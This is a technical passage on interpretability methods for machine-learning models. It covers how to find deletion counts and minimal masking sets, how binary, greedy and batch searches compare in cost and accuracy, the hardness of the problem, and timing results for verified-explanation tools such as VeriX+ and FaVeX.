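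A scan to the first crossing gives the smallest $k$ for the ranking, but the resulting set may contain superfluous features. In the four-feature model, the one-at-a-time ranking C, D, A, B has a count of 4 at a threshold of one half. Unmasking B raises the output to 0.6, so B is a breaking point. C and D are superfluous because masking A and B is enough. No search along that ranking can find this smaller set, since A and B don't come first.

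An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how much the order matters. It uses the network from the previous section whose output is the first part minus the second plus the third, where each part has the value $x$. They count the output node as a fourth part and remove parts in the order first, third, second, output. Binary search first tries removing the first and third parts, which leaves $-x$, and then only the first, which leaves 0. Both tests fail, so the search keeps the whole network, although the third part and the output node would be enough.

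If the second and third parts are swapped in the order, the same search finds the smallest possible circuit. Its first test removes the first and second parts, which leaves $x$, and its next test shows that the third part has to stay. A search that removed parts one at a time in this order and stopped at the first failure would have kept everything, because removing the first part alone changes the output. Skipping intermediate steps can therefore help when the goal is to remove as many parts as possible, but it can only hurt when the goal is to find the first crossing of a deletion curve.

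### The cost of a large comparison

For one ranking of a 224 × 224 image, a full scan takes 50,176 evaluations, while binary search needs at most 16 after the end check. Comparing ten attribution methods on 1,000 images takes about 502 million evaluations by full scan and at most 160,000 by binary search. The end check adds at most 1,000 evaluations, one per image, because the fully masked image is the same for all ten rankings.

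Gevaert and colleagues ran experiments of similar size, scoring 14 attribution methods on 256 images from each of eight datasets. Three of the datasets had images of 224 × 224 pixels. For each of those three, finding every flip count with a pixel-by-pixel scan would take up to 180 million evaluations, since the scan can stop at the flip. Binary search would take about 57,000.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest computing the area under the deletion curve with a fixed number of equal steps on large images. They also use a deletion test that masks whole superpixels. Each image has only about 100 of these, so even a full scan is feasible and would take about a million evaluations for 1,000 images and ten methods. The resulting count of superpixels is not comparable with a count of pixels, and a method that marks scattered pixels may do worse than it would in a test that masks single pixels.

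Binary search loses some of its advantage when the tester wants more than one number. Each threshold needs its own search, although the searches can share evaluations. Five thresholds take at most 80 evaluations after the end check, far fewer than the 50,176 of a full scan over pixels. For 100 superpixels, five searches take up to 35 evaluations, while a full scan takes 100 but also gives the area under the curve and reveals any rises in it.

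### Running evaluations in parallel

Waiting time depends on whether the evaluations can be batched as well as on how many there are. In a full scan, the tester can prepare all the masked inputs in advance and run them in large batches. In a binary search, the tester has to wait for each output before choosing the next midpoint.

Suppose a processor handles 256 masked images at once, and a batch takes the same time however full it is. A full scan of 50,176 pixels takes 196 batches, while a binary search takes 16 batches of one image each. Binary search uses 3,136 times fewer evaluations but is only about 12 times faster. If the count is 200, a scan that stops at the first crossing finds it in the first batch, 16 times faster than binary search.

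The tester can also test several points per round. With $m$ evenly spaced points, each round divides the interval into $m+1$ parts, and the search continues in the part that ends at the first tested point at or below the threshold. The number of rounds is at most $\lceil \log_{m+1} d \rceil$. For 50,176 pixels, after the end check:

| Points per round | Rounds | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
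| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 255 | 2 | 510 |

Testing 15 points per round thus cuts the wait from 16 rounds to four, but needs nearly four times as many evaluations. It gives the same guarantee as binary search, since the output is still above the threshold at one end of the interval and not at the other. It is also more likely to find an early crossing. The first round tests the curve about every 3,136 pixels, so it cannot miss any longer stretch below the threshold, whereas binary search can discard the first half of the curve after one test.

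Ordinary binary search can also fill the batches when a comparison covers many inputs. Testing ten methods on 1,000 images takes 10,000 independent searches, so the tester can run the first midpoint of every search together, then the second, and so on. The wait between steps is a drawback mainly when a user needs the count for a single input quickly.

### A comparison of the two searches on another task

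How often binary search misses the first crossing depends on the curves. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, compared binary search with a left-to-right search on a task without masking. In their task, an organisation such as a lender explains its classifier by publishing example cases with their outcomes. Applicants can use examples close to the decision boundary to work out what to misreport, so the organisation withholds the closest ones, but as few as it can while keeping applicants' certainty below a target. As with the deletion count, the goal is to find the least removal at which a curve reaches a given level.

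Yan and Zhang's tables cover nine curves for a linear model of credit-card default, with ten targets each. The curves combine three measures of certainty with three limits on how far applicants can misreport. Binary search gave the same answer as the left-to-right search in 76 of the 90 cases. In the other 14, it withheld 10 to 55 percentage points more than needed. In one of the two worst cases, it withheld 70% of the examples when 15% would have been enough.

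All 14 errors were at one of the three lowest targets on their curve, and seven of the nine curves had at least one error. The curves fell steeply at first and then levelled off, so near the lowest targets a small bump could change the result of a comparison. The 90 cases are far from independent, since the ten targets on a curve share the same bumps. For small neural networks, where the curves were smoother and fell further, Yan and Zhang report that binary search matched the best answer.

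Judging by the tables, binary search would also probably have saved few steps. Withholding 5% or 10% of the examples was best in 81 of the 90 cases. Searching upward from 0% in 5-point increments reaches those amounts in one or two steps, while binary search between 0% and 75% takes about four. Yan and Zhang suggest trying small amounts first when certainty differs little between the two ends of the curve.

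These error rates do not apply to deletion curves, but the reason for the errors should. If a deletion curve drops quickly and then has a long, nearly flat tail, binary search is most likely to return a late crossing when the threshold is close to the level of the tail. A higher threshold, on the steep part of the curve, is safer.

### How a wrong crossing can reverse a comparison

Suppose method P produces the eight-feature curve, and method Q ranks the same features differently:

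| Features masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Method Q | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At one half, the deletion counts are 3 for P and 5 for Q, so P is better. P also has the smaller area, 4.14 against 4.46. Binary search returns 6 for P and 5 for Q, which puts Q ahead.

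Binary search does not reliably find the lasting crossing either, although it did here, returning 6 for P and 5 for Q. Suppose the input is a text, and the tester adds four padding tokens that have no effect on the output and come last in both rankings. The curves now have 12 steps, and the output stays at 0.05 from the eighth onward. For P, binary search tests 6, 3, 1 and 2 and returns 3. For Q, it still returns 5. P is ahead again, although the model uses the text exactly as before.

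Binary search can overestimate the deletion count but never underestimate it, so averaging over more inputs does not remove the error. Suppose attribution method P has a true mean count of 100 pixels and method Q has a true mean of 150. If binary search overestimates the count by 1,000 pixels on one in ten of P's images and is always right for Q, P's measured mean is 200 and Q appears better. A method whose curves have more early dips is at a disadvantage, even if those dips show that masking a few of its top features is enough.

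The tester can check a random sample of the inputs to measure how often binary search misses an earlier crossing. If binary search returns $k$, scanning the values below $k$ shows whether there was an earlier crossing and takes fewer than $k$ evaluations. For 50 images, two methods and values of $k$ around 1,000 pixels, this takes about 100,000 evaluations, compared with about five million for full scans. The tester should report the share of inputs with an earlier crossing separately for each method. If the share differs between the methods, or is large enough to affect their order, the tester should use scans for the whole comparison, on superpixels if single pixels would take too many evaluations.

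## Finding a minimal masking set without a given ranking

A deletion count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest masking set, because unnecessary features may come first in the ranking, as C and D did in one ranking of the four-feature model. A ranking that starts with the members of a smallest masking set has a count equal to the size of that set, so this size is the lowest count that any ranking of the input can achieve. Finding it requires searching over sets of features instead of going down a ranked list.

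### Three strengths of minimality

Restoring a feature means putting back its original value. As before, $T$ is the output that masking must reach. A masking set can be minimal in three senses, each stronger than the last:

- It is locally minimal if restoring any single feature lifts the output back above $T$.
- It is irreducible if restoring any group of its features, large or small, lifts the output back above $T$.
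- It is a smallest masking set if no masking set has fewer features.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a set "minimal" if no single feature can be removed from it and "minimum" if no other set is smaller. Hadad, Katz and Bassan, whose work on circuits supplied the earlier counterexample to the monotone set condition, use the terms local, subset and cardinal minimality.

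Hadad and colleagues distinguish the three with a toy network of six parts and two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first part carries $x_2$, the second and third carry $x_1$, and the fourth and fifth carry $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The sixth part is always 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six parts, which is $x_2$ because equal bits cancel. A circuit, meaning the parts one keeps, is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

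Their definitions concern parts to keep, but they carry over to masking if we treat a kept part as a masked feature, a faithful circuit as a masking set, and removing a part from the circuit as restoring a feature. In the toy network, a circuit is faithful if $x_1$ occurs an even number of times among its parts and $x_2$ an odd number of times. The matching model for masking has six features and outputs 1 when none are masked. The output drops to 0 only if the number of masked features among 2, 3, 4 and 5 is even and the number among 1, 4 and 5 is odd.

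| Masked features | Locally minimal | Irreducible | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 2, 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the first five features masked, restoring any one of them brings the output back to 1, so all five seem necessary. Yet masking the first alone is enough. (Hadad and colleagues offer the first five parts as a circuit with a single essential part. In fact removing any of the five changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal too.)

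Under the monotone set condition, every locally minimal set is irreducible (see the section on monotonicity), but an irreducible set can still be larger than the smallest one. The four-feature model satisfies the condition. At a threshold of 0.8, masking C alone is enough, because it lowers the output to 0.75. Masking A and B together lowers it to 0.4, while masking only one of them leaves it at 1. The pair is therefore irreducible, even though it has twice as many features as necessary.

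### Testing every subset

The most reliable search tests every single feature, then every pair, then every set of three, and stops at the first masking set. By then it has ruled out all smaller sets, so the result is a smallest masking set on any model. If the smallest set has $k$ features, the number of evaluations is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \binom{d}{i}.$$

Testing every subset of up to $k$ superpixels out of 100 takes 166,750 evaluations if $k = 3$ and about 79 million if $k = 5$. An input divided into 20 groups has only about a million subsets in total, so a complete search is feasible. If we stop a search early, after finding that no set of up to three features reaches the threshold, we still know that the smallest masking set has at least four.

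### Adding features greedily

Greedy addition builds one set by masking one feature at a time. At each step it tries every feature not yet masked and masks the one that lowers the output most. It stops when the output reaches $T$. The first step takes $d$ evaluations, the second $d - 1$, and so on, so a set of $k$ features takes $k(2d - k + 1)/2$ evaluations. With 100 features and a final set of 10, that is 955 evaluations.

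On the four-feature model at a threshold of one half, greedy addition masks everything. The table gives the output that each choice would produce.

| Step | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Mask D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | C |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 0.60 | D |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | – | A |
| 4 | – | 0 | – | – | B |

Because A and B are redundant, the search picks neither until it has picked both C and D. It uses ten evaluations to find a set of four. Testing single features and then pairs, in alphabetical order, would have reached A and B together on the fifth evaluation. The two methods compare very differently in number of evaluations when there are realistic numbers of features, but any search that judges features one at a time can still go wrong when some are redundant.

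### Words that change a document's class

Research on such searches predates most work on deletion curves. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014) defined the explanation of a document's class as an irreducible masking set of words, with a change of class as the threshold. Their main application was helping firms keep their adverts off pages with adult content. For one such page, the explanation was a set of six words that included "welcome", "enter" and "adult". The first two are relevant because many adult sites open with a page asking visitors to confirm their age.

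Martens and Provost considered testing all subsets but judged it practical only for very short texts, such as search queries and tweets. Their method, SEDC, extends greedy addition into a best-first search. It stores every partial set it has tested and extends the one that has moved the score furthest towards another class, even if that means returning to an earlier set. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. On the four-feature model, it would first return all four features and, if it kept running, would eventually find the set of A and B.

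Martens and Provost prove that, for a linear model, the first set SEDC finds has the minimum possible size, because the search adds words in decreasing order of contribution. The proof covers features that record word presence, word counts or weighted frequencies. It does not extend to nonlinear models or to multiclass problems where each class has its own linear model.

They tested SEDC on classifiers trained on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per set, the search explained 84% of the test pages for a linear classifier and 82% for a nonlinear one. The smallest sets averaged 15.1 and 11.1 words, respectively. A page also tended to have many equally small sets. The search found an average of 12 for the linear model and 18 for the nonlinear one, even though it stopped expanding once it had at least ten explanations. The size of the smallest masking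 set is therefore better defined than which words it contains, and a user who sees only one set may wrongly conclude that the other words do not matter.

Martens and Provost also tried to shrink their sets afterwards. Restoring words never gave a smaller valid set. They then tried replacing two words with one other word, three with two, and so on up to five, which shortened the set by one word in fewer than 1% of cases. This suggests that the traps in the four-feature model were rare for these classifiers. It does not prove that the sets were the smallest possible, because the replacements covered only nearby alternatives and the search skipped any case with more than 5,000 of them.

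Later papers adopted the definition. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) calls such a set the "evidence counterfactual", and *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the search to segments of an image. Not every implementation guarantees that the set is minimal. The one in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* stops at the first explanation it finds, and the paper warns that masking only part of that set may also change the class.

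### Restoring features one by one

A restoring pass starts from a masking set, such as the result of a greedy search or the fully masked input, and tries to put features back:

```
S = a masking set
for each feature i in S, in some order:
    if masking S without i still brings the output to T or below:
        take i out of S
return S
```

The pass takes one evaluation per feature in the initial set. In the four-feature model, greedy addition left all four features masked and the output at 0. Restoring C raises the output to 0.25, and restoring D as well raises it to 0.40, which is still below one half. Restoring either A or B would then raise it to 1, so the pass leaves both masked and ends with the smallest masking set after four evaluations.

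Under the monotone set condition, one pass always produces an irreducible set. If restoring a feature fails at some point in the pass, it would also fail at the end, when fewer features are masked. The final set is therefore locally minimal, and under the condition every locally minimal set is irreducible. Hadad and colleagues prove the equivalent result for circuits.

Without the condition, a restoration that fails early in the pass may succeed later. Take an additive model with an intact output of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Masking feature P lowers the output by 0.3, masking R lowers it by 0.6, and masking Q raises it by 0.2. With all three masked, the output is 0.3. Restoring P would raise it to 0.6, so P stays masked. Restoring Q lowers it to 0.1, and restoring R after that would raise it to 0.7, so the pass ends with P and R masked. But with Q restored, restoring P would now succeed,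 because masking R alone gives 0.4.

A second pass would restore P. Repeating the passes until one restores nothing guarantees a locally minimal set on any model, because the last pass has tested every remaining feature. In the worst case, each pass restores only one feature, and the total is $d + (d-1) + \dots + 1 = d(d+1)/2$ evaluations, or 5,050 for 100 features.

Repeated passes can still stop at a masking set that is larger than necessary. In the six-feature model, starting from the fully masked input, the first pass restores feature 6 and later passes restore nothing, whatever the order. This leaves five features masked when masking one would be enough. Any further progress requires restoring a pair of features at once, such as 2 and 3. Hadad and colleagues construct networks with any number of parts that cancel in pairs, so the number of unnecessarily masked features can be arbitrarily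 large.

| Search | Most evaluations for 100 features | Result on any model | Result under the monotone set condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset, by size | About $10^{30}$ | Smallest | Smallest |
| Greedy addition | 5,050 | A masking set | A masking set |
| One restoring pass | 100 | A masking set | Irreducible |
| Repeated passes | 5,050 | Locally minimal | Irreducible |

All four rows assume that the fully masked input reaches the threshold.

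The order in which features are restored affects the size of the result even when the condition holds. In the four-feature model at a threshold of 0.8, starting from the fully masked input and restoring features in the order A, B, C, D leaves only C masked, while the order C, D, A, B leaves A and B masked. Restoring the least important features first is sensible, but Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the search is meant to discover which features are important. An attribution can supply the order. The search then depends on the attribution again, but less than a deletion count does, because a poor order still produces an irreducible set when the condition holds.

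Starting the search from the top $K$ features of a ranking, or from a greedy result, leaves more of the original input in place than starting from the fully masked input. It also takes only one evaluation per feature in the starting set.

Testing each restoration separately and then making all the successful ones at once does not work because, as Boumazouza and colleagues note, two features that are each irrelevant alone may be critical together. In the four-feature model with everything masked and a threshold of 0.8, restoring only A gives 0.6 and restoring only C gives 0.25, both below the threshold. Restoring both gives 0.85, which is above it. Restoring several features at once therefore requires testing them together.

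### Masking sets and sufficient sets

Instead of asking which features to mask, one can ask which features are enough to keep the output up. For a fixed replacement value, call a set sufficient if masking all the other features leaves the output above $T$. Under the monotone set condition, the two kinds of set determine each other:

$$S \text{ is a masking set} \iff S \text{ shares a feature with every sufficient set.}$$

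For the first direction, suppose that $S$ shares no feature with some sufficient set $U$. Then every feature in $S$ is outside $U$. Masking all the features outside $U$ leaves the output above $T$, so by the condition masking only $S$ also leaves it above $T$, and $S$ is not a masking set. For the other direction, suppose that $S$ is not a masking set. Then masking $S$ leaves the output above $T$, so the features outside $S$ form a sufficient set that shares no feature with $S$.

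A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The smallest masking set is therefore the smallest hitting set of the sufficient sets, and the smallest sufficient set is the smallest hitting set of the masking sets. In the four-feature model at a threshold of one half, A and B are each sufficient alone, but C and D together are not, so the smallest masking set is {A, B}. At a threshold of 0.8, the irreducible sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. Either {C} or {A, B} hits both, and these are the two irreducible masking sets found earlier.

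The duality gives lower bounds, which none of the searches above except subset testing can provide. Any masking set must contain at least one feature from each known sufficient set, so the smallest hitting set for the known sufficient sets is no larger than the smallest masking set. If no two of the known sufficient sets share a feature, the bound is the number of sets. For the four-feature model at one half, one evaluation shows that A is sufficient, a second shows that B is, and a third shows that masking both is enough. Together, these evaluations prove that no smaller masking set exists.

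Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for circuits. Applied to masking, the algorithm starts from the fully masked input and restores each feature alone, then every pair, then every set of three, recording which restorations lift the output above $T$. After each size, it computes the smallest hitting set of the sufficient sets found so far and masks it. If the output falls to $T$ or below, that hitting set is a smallest masking set. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of a smallest masking set, and the algorithm moves on to restoring larger sets. Computing a smallest hitting set is itself NP-complete, but it needs no model evaluations, and modern solvers often do it quickly.

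An experiment with this approach used a digit classifier with 31 neurons and tested sets of up to three. In some runs, the circuit found by a single pass of removals matched the lower bound on size, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. The approach suits inputs with small sufficient sets, because those are quick to enumerate. Such inputs are highly redundant, so their masking sets tend to be large, and testing subsets of growing size would take too long. If masking a few features is enough to lower the output, testing subsets directly is faster.

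### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that gives upper and lower bounds, though they intended it for explaining decisions. The search starts from the intact input and uses backward selection, repeatedly masking whichever feature lowers the output least, until all are masked. It then restores features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the level required for the decision. The restored features form a sufficient set. The search masks that set permanently and repeats the process on the remaining features, stopping when they no longer support the decision. Finding $k$ sufficient sets takes on the order of $kd^2$ evaluations.

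Carter and colleagues want each set to contain no smaller sufficient set, but they prove only that no single feature can be removed without making the set insufficient. They also prove that masking all the sets together undoes the decision. The union of the sets is therefore a masking set, and the smallest masking set has at most as many features as the union. Because the sets do not overlap, the duality implies that the smallest masking set also has at least as many features as there are sets, provided the monotone set condition holds. In the four-feature model at a threshold of one half, the search finds B, then A, and stops because C and D reach only 0.4, so both bounds are 2.

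The gap is usually wider. In one beer review that a model judged positive about aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words that each supported the judgement. If the condition holds, every masking set for that review has at least three words. Their paper also describes a model that takes the highest of several scores. Each score is computed from its own group of features and reaches the required level only when the whole group is unmasked. With three groups of five words, the union has 15 words, but masking one word from each group is enough, so the lower bound of three is exact and the upper bound of 15 is five times the minimum.

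If the condition fails, the lower bound can be badly wrong. In the six-feature model, each of features 1 to 5 is sufficient alone, because restoring it in the fully masked input brings the output back to 1. By the bound, every masking set would need at least five features, but masking feature 1 alone is enough.

Carter and colleagues prefer sufficient sets because searches for features to remove can produce adversarial artefacts that are hard to interpret. This concern is reasonable when the search can choose freely among thousands of pixels. But testing a small sufficient set requires masking almost everything else, which is also the weakness of insertion tests.

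### How hard the smallest set is to find

All the fast searches can miss the smallest masking set, and complexity theory explains why we shouldn't expect a fast search that always finds it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study classifiers with two classes and features that are either 0 or 1. Their first problem is to decide whether changing at most $k$ features can change the class. This is the smallest masking set problem when masking a feature flips its value. Their second is to decide whether some set of at most $k$ features guarantees the class whatever values the others take, which is a stricter kind of sufficient set than the one above.

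| Model | Fewest features to change the class | Smallest set that guarantees the class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (perceptron) | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm exists for NP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still, since they are believed to remain intractable even if NP problems could be solved instantly. The results for decision trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation in which branches may merge but no path tests the same feature twice.

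For a linear classifier, it is again enough to change the features from the largest contribution down. For a decision tree, the algorithm works up from the leaves, giving each node a count of changes. A leaf with the other class gets 0, and a leaf with the original class gets infinity. Each branching point takes the smaller of its two branches' counts, after adding 1 to any branch that the input would have to change to follow. The count at the root is the smallest number of changes needed to reach the other class.

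The proof for neural networks uses vertex cover, the hard problem of finding the fewest points in a graph that touch every edge. Barceló and colleagues give the network one feature per point and build it so that it outputs 1 if every edge has at least one endpoint set to 1. The output is 0 when all features are 0. Changing it requires setting the points of a vertex cover to 1, so finding the fewest changes also finds the smallest cover. Setting more points to 1 never undoes a cover, so the problem is hard even for networks that satisfy the monotone set condition.

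The same construction shows that an irreducible set can be much larger than a smallest one. In a graph where one central point is joined to 100 others and there are no other edges, changing the central point is enough. Changing all 100 outer points is also enough, but changing only some of them is not. A restoring pass that begins with the central point restores it and leaves the other 100 changed. Greedy addition picks the central point in its first step, so it finds the smallest set on this graph while this restoring pass does not, the reverse of what happened in the four-feature model.

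The problem in the second column is harder for neural networks because even checking a candidate set is difficult when the other features may take any values. With a fixed replacement value, one evaluation is enough to check a candidate, so the problem is no harder than NP. The table gives worst-case complexity, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge does not measure how hard a particular model is to explain in practice. One input may well have a small masking set and a matching lower bound that are both easy to find.

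Accepting an approximate answer does not always make the problem easier. The second problem can be relaxed so that the chosen features only have to preserve the class with probability $\delta$ when the others are random. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) summarises what is known about this version. For general classifiers such as neural networks, Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha > 0$. Since no set has more than $d$ features, that leaves almost no useful guarantee. In 2023 Kozachinskiy proved a similar result for decision trees, under a somewhat stronger assumption.

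Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for linear models, if the user accepts a probability within a small margin of $\delta$. One of their examples also shows how much the two kinds of set can differ. The input has 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The classifier gives the first a weight of 1,000 and each of the others a weight of 1, and it predicts class 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. Guaranteeing the class requires fixing 251 features, the first and any 250 others. If a probability of 99.9999% is acceptable, fixing the first feature alone is enough. That feature is also the smallest masking set, because setting it to zero lowers the sum from 1,999 to 999.

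## What one-by-one and batch searches cost in practice

A restoring pass checks each feature in its starting set once, but testing several features together can reduce the number of checks. Timings for both approaches come from research on verified explanations, where each check is slow enough for the difference to matter.

### What a check involves

A verified explanation is a set of features that fixes the prediction, however the other features change within a set bound. Write $A$ for this set and $\varepsilon$ for the bound. Then every input $x'$ must get the same class as $x$ if

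$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin A.$$

The one-by-one search starts with all features fixed at their original values and goes through them in some order. At each step, it lets the next feature vary along with those already freed and calls a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the class cannot change or to find an input that changes it. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it permanently. A restoring pass works the same way but restores features instead of freeing them.

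A masked evaluation runs the model on one input and always returns a number. A verifier has to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs, which is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, and it may reach its time limit without an answer. When Hadad and colleagues searched one by one for circuits in a digit classifier with 31 neurons, a search took 0.31 seconds on average with sample inputs and 612 seconds with proofs. Each check took about 0.01 seconds with sample inputs and 20 seconds with proofs.

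The number of checks also applies to masking sets, because it depends only on which checks pass, but the running times do not. The monotone set condition always holds for verified explanations but can fail when masking uses a single replacement value.

### Testing half of the features at once

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a program with a batch search. Each check in this search also frees everything the search has freed so far.

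```
search(group):
    if group has one feature:
        if the check passes with it freed: free it
        else: fix it
        return
    P, Q = first half and second half of group
    if the check passes with P freed:
        free P
        if the check passes with Q freed: free Q
        else if Q has one feature: fix it
        else: search(Q)
    else:
        if P has one feature: fix it
        else: search(P)
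        search(Q)
```

Suppose only the last of 1,024 features matters. The batch search frees the first 512 with one check, fails on the other 512, frees the next 256, and so on. It finishes after 20 checks, compared with 1,024 for the one-by-one pass.

Both searches end with the same set. If a group passes, each of its features would also have passed in the one-by-one search, because fewer features vary at that point. If a group fails, the search splits it and tests the halves in the original order. By the time it tests a single feature, it has freed exactly the features that the one-by-one search would have freed by then.

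This argument relies on the monotone set condition. In the six-feature XOR model from the previous section, which violates the condition, one-by-one restoring leaves five features masked. The batch search fails to restore any of the first three features, alone or together, then restores features 4 and 5 in one step and feature 6 after that. It ends with three features masked because it never tests restoring 4 without 5.

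When every feature matters, the batch search needs more checks than the one-by-one pass. Wu and colleagues write $k_n$ for the number of checks with $n$ features. One check on the first half fails, and then the search has to go through both halves, so

$$k_{2m} = 2k_m + 1, \qquad k_{2m+1} = k_{m+1} + k_m + 1.$$

With $k_1 = 1$, the solution is $k_n = 2n - 1$, nearly twice the $n$ checks of the one-by-one pass. The actual procedure needs fewer checks because it does not retest a feature that has just failed as one half of a pair. This reduces $k_2$ from 3 to 2 and gives a total of $\tfrac{3}{2}n - 1$ when $n$ is a power of two. For 1,024 features, that is 1,535 checks.

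### Times for VeriX+

Wu and colleagues ran their searches on the first 100 test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They bounded changes to the image at 5% for digits and 1% for the other two datasets, and left out images whose class could not be altered within that bound. The networks were small, and the fully connected ones had 20 hidden units.

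The original one-by-one program took 92.3 seconds per image on the fully connected network for digits and 614.9 on the one for traffic signs. VeriX+ reduced these times partly by changing the check itself. To prove that the class cannot change, the verifier has to rule out each of the nine other classes in turn. VeriX+ starts with the most likely of these, so a check that is going to fail usually fails early. This reordering reduced the times to 81.4 and 488.0 seconds, and the batch search then reduced them to 29.6 and 233.8. The next table compares the two searches, both with the reordering.

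| Network | Share of pixels in the final set | One by one (s) | Batch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 13% | 398.9 | 46.3 |
| Digits, fully connected | 24% | 81.4 | 29.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 52% | 488.0 | 233.8 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 56% | 1,312.7 | 394.0 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 58% | 357.7 | 292.2 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 65% | 1,033.5 | 448.2 |

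The batch search helps less when more pixels matter. For fully connected networks, the speed-up falls from 2.8 times on digits to 1.2 times on photographs. For convolutional networks, it falls from 8.6 times to 2.3 times.

The number of checks cannot explain all of the saving. In the last row, about 665 of 1,024 pixels matter. Even if they all came last in the order, the batch search would need about 1,000 checks, nearly as many as the one-by-one pass, yet it was more than twice as fast. This is probably because a passing check needs nine proofs, while a failing one can stop at the first rival. The one-by-one pass makes a passing check for every pixel it frees, whereas the batch search can free many pixels with one. A masked evaluation takes equally long whether it passes or fails, so a search for masking sets would not save time by making fewer passing checks in place of failing ones.

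The order of the features affected the size of the sets more than the choice of search did. For each pixel, VeriX+ can compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies. It then frees the pixels with the highest bounds first. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, this ordering reduced the average set from 529 pixels to 334 and the batch search's time from 233.8 seconds to 149.7.

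### QuickXplain

Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding small sets of conflicting constraints. When the first half of a group fails, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting either. If the second half passes, QuickXplain frees those features before the one-by-one pass would have reached them. The resulting set can therefore differ from that of the one-by-one pass, and in these tests it was usually a little smaller, but the extra checks take time.

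With the original order, QuickXplain reduced the average set on the fully connected traffic-sign network from 529 pixels to 485 but took 286.6 seconds instead of 233.8. With the order based on bounds, its sets were less than one pixel smaller on average across all six networks, and it took 13% to 33% longer than the batch search. QuickXplain is therefore mainly useful when the tester has no good order to start from.

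### Larger networks and a hybrid

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared one-by-one and batch search using the same verifier for both. On fully connected networks with 20 or 100 hidden units, the batch search was faster in all five tests, by 31% to 64%. The final sets there contained 9% to 34% of the pixels. On larger convolutional networks, one-by-one search was faster in three tests out of four:

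| Network | Share of pixels in the final set | One by one (s) | Batch (s) | FaVeX (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 32% | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 |
| 3 layers, photographs | 45% | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,151 |
| 7 layers, digits | 58% | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
| 7 layers, photographs | 72% | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large sets. If most groups contain a feature that matters, the batch search has to split nearly all of them down to single features, and every failed group adds a check. The figures support this, since the batch search won only where the set was smallest. The exact gaps are uncertain because the figures are averages over ten images for the three-layer networks and only three for the seven-layer ones.

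The last column shows their own program, FaVeX, which combines the two searches. It starts by testing all features together and halves each group that fails. As soon as a single feature fails or the verifier runs out of time on it, FaVeX tests all remaining features one by one. The least important features come first, so once one of them turns out to matter, most of the later ones probably do too. Group checks get only a tenth of the time limit for single features, so FaVeX spends less time on groups that won't pass.

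FaVeX also speeds up each check, mainly by starting the search for a class-changing input from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous check. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of switching to one-by-one search separately. With everything else in place, the switch cut the time from 5,407 seconds to 4,447 on the seven-layer digit network and from 8,305 to 6,533 on the photograph network. On photographs, however, the complete program was only 5% faster than plain one-by-one search.

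Time limits also weaken the guarantee, because a search that fixes every feature on which the verifier times out still returns a valid explanation but may include unnecessary features. On the seven-layer digit network, with a limit of 60 seconds per check, such a search took 14,318 seconds per image and did not show that any of the 452 pixels in the average set was necessary.

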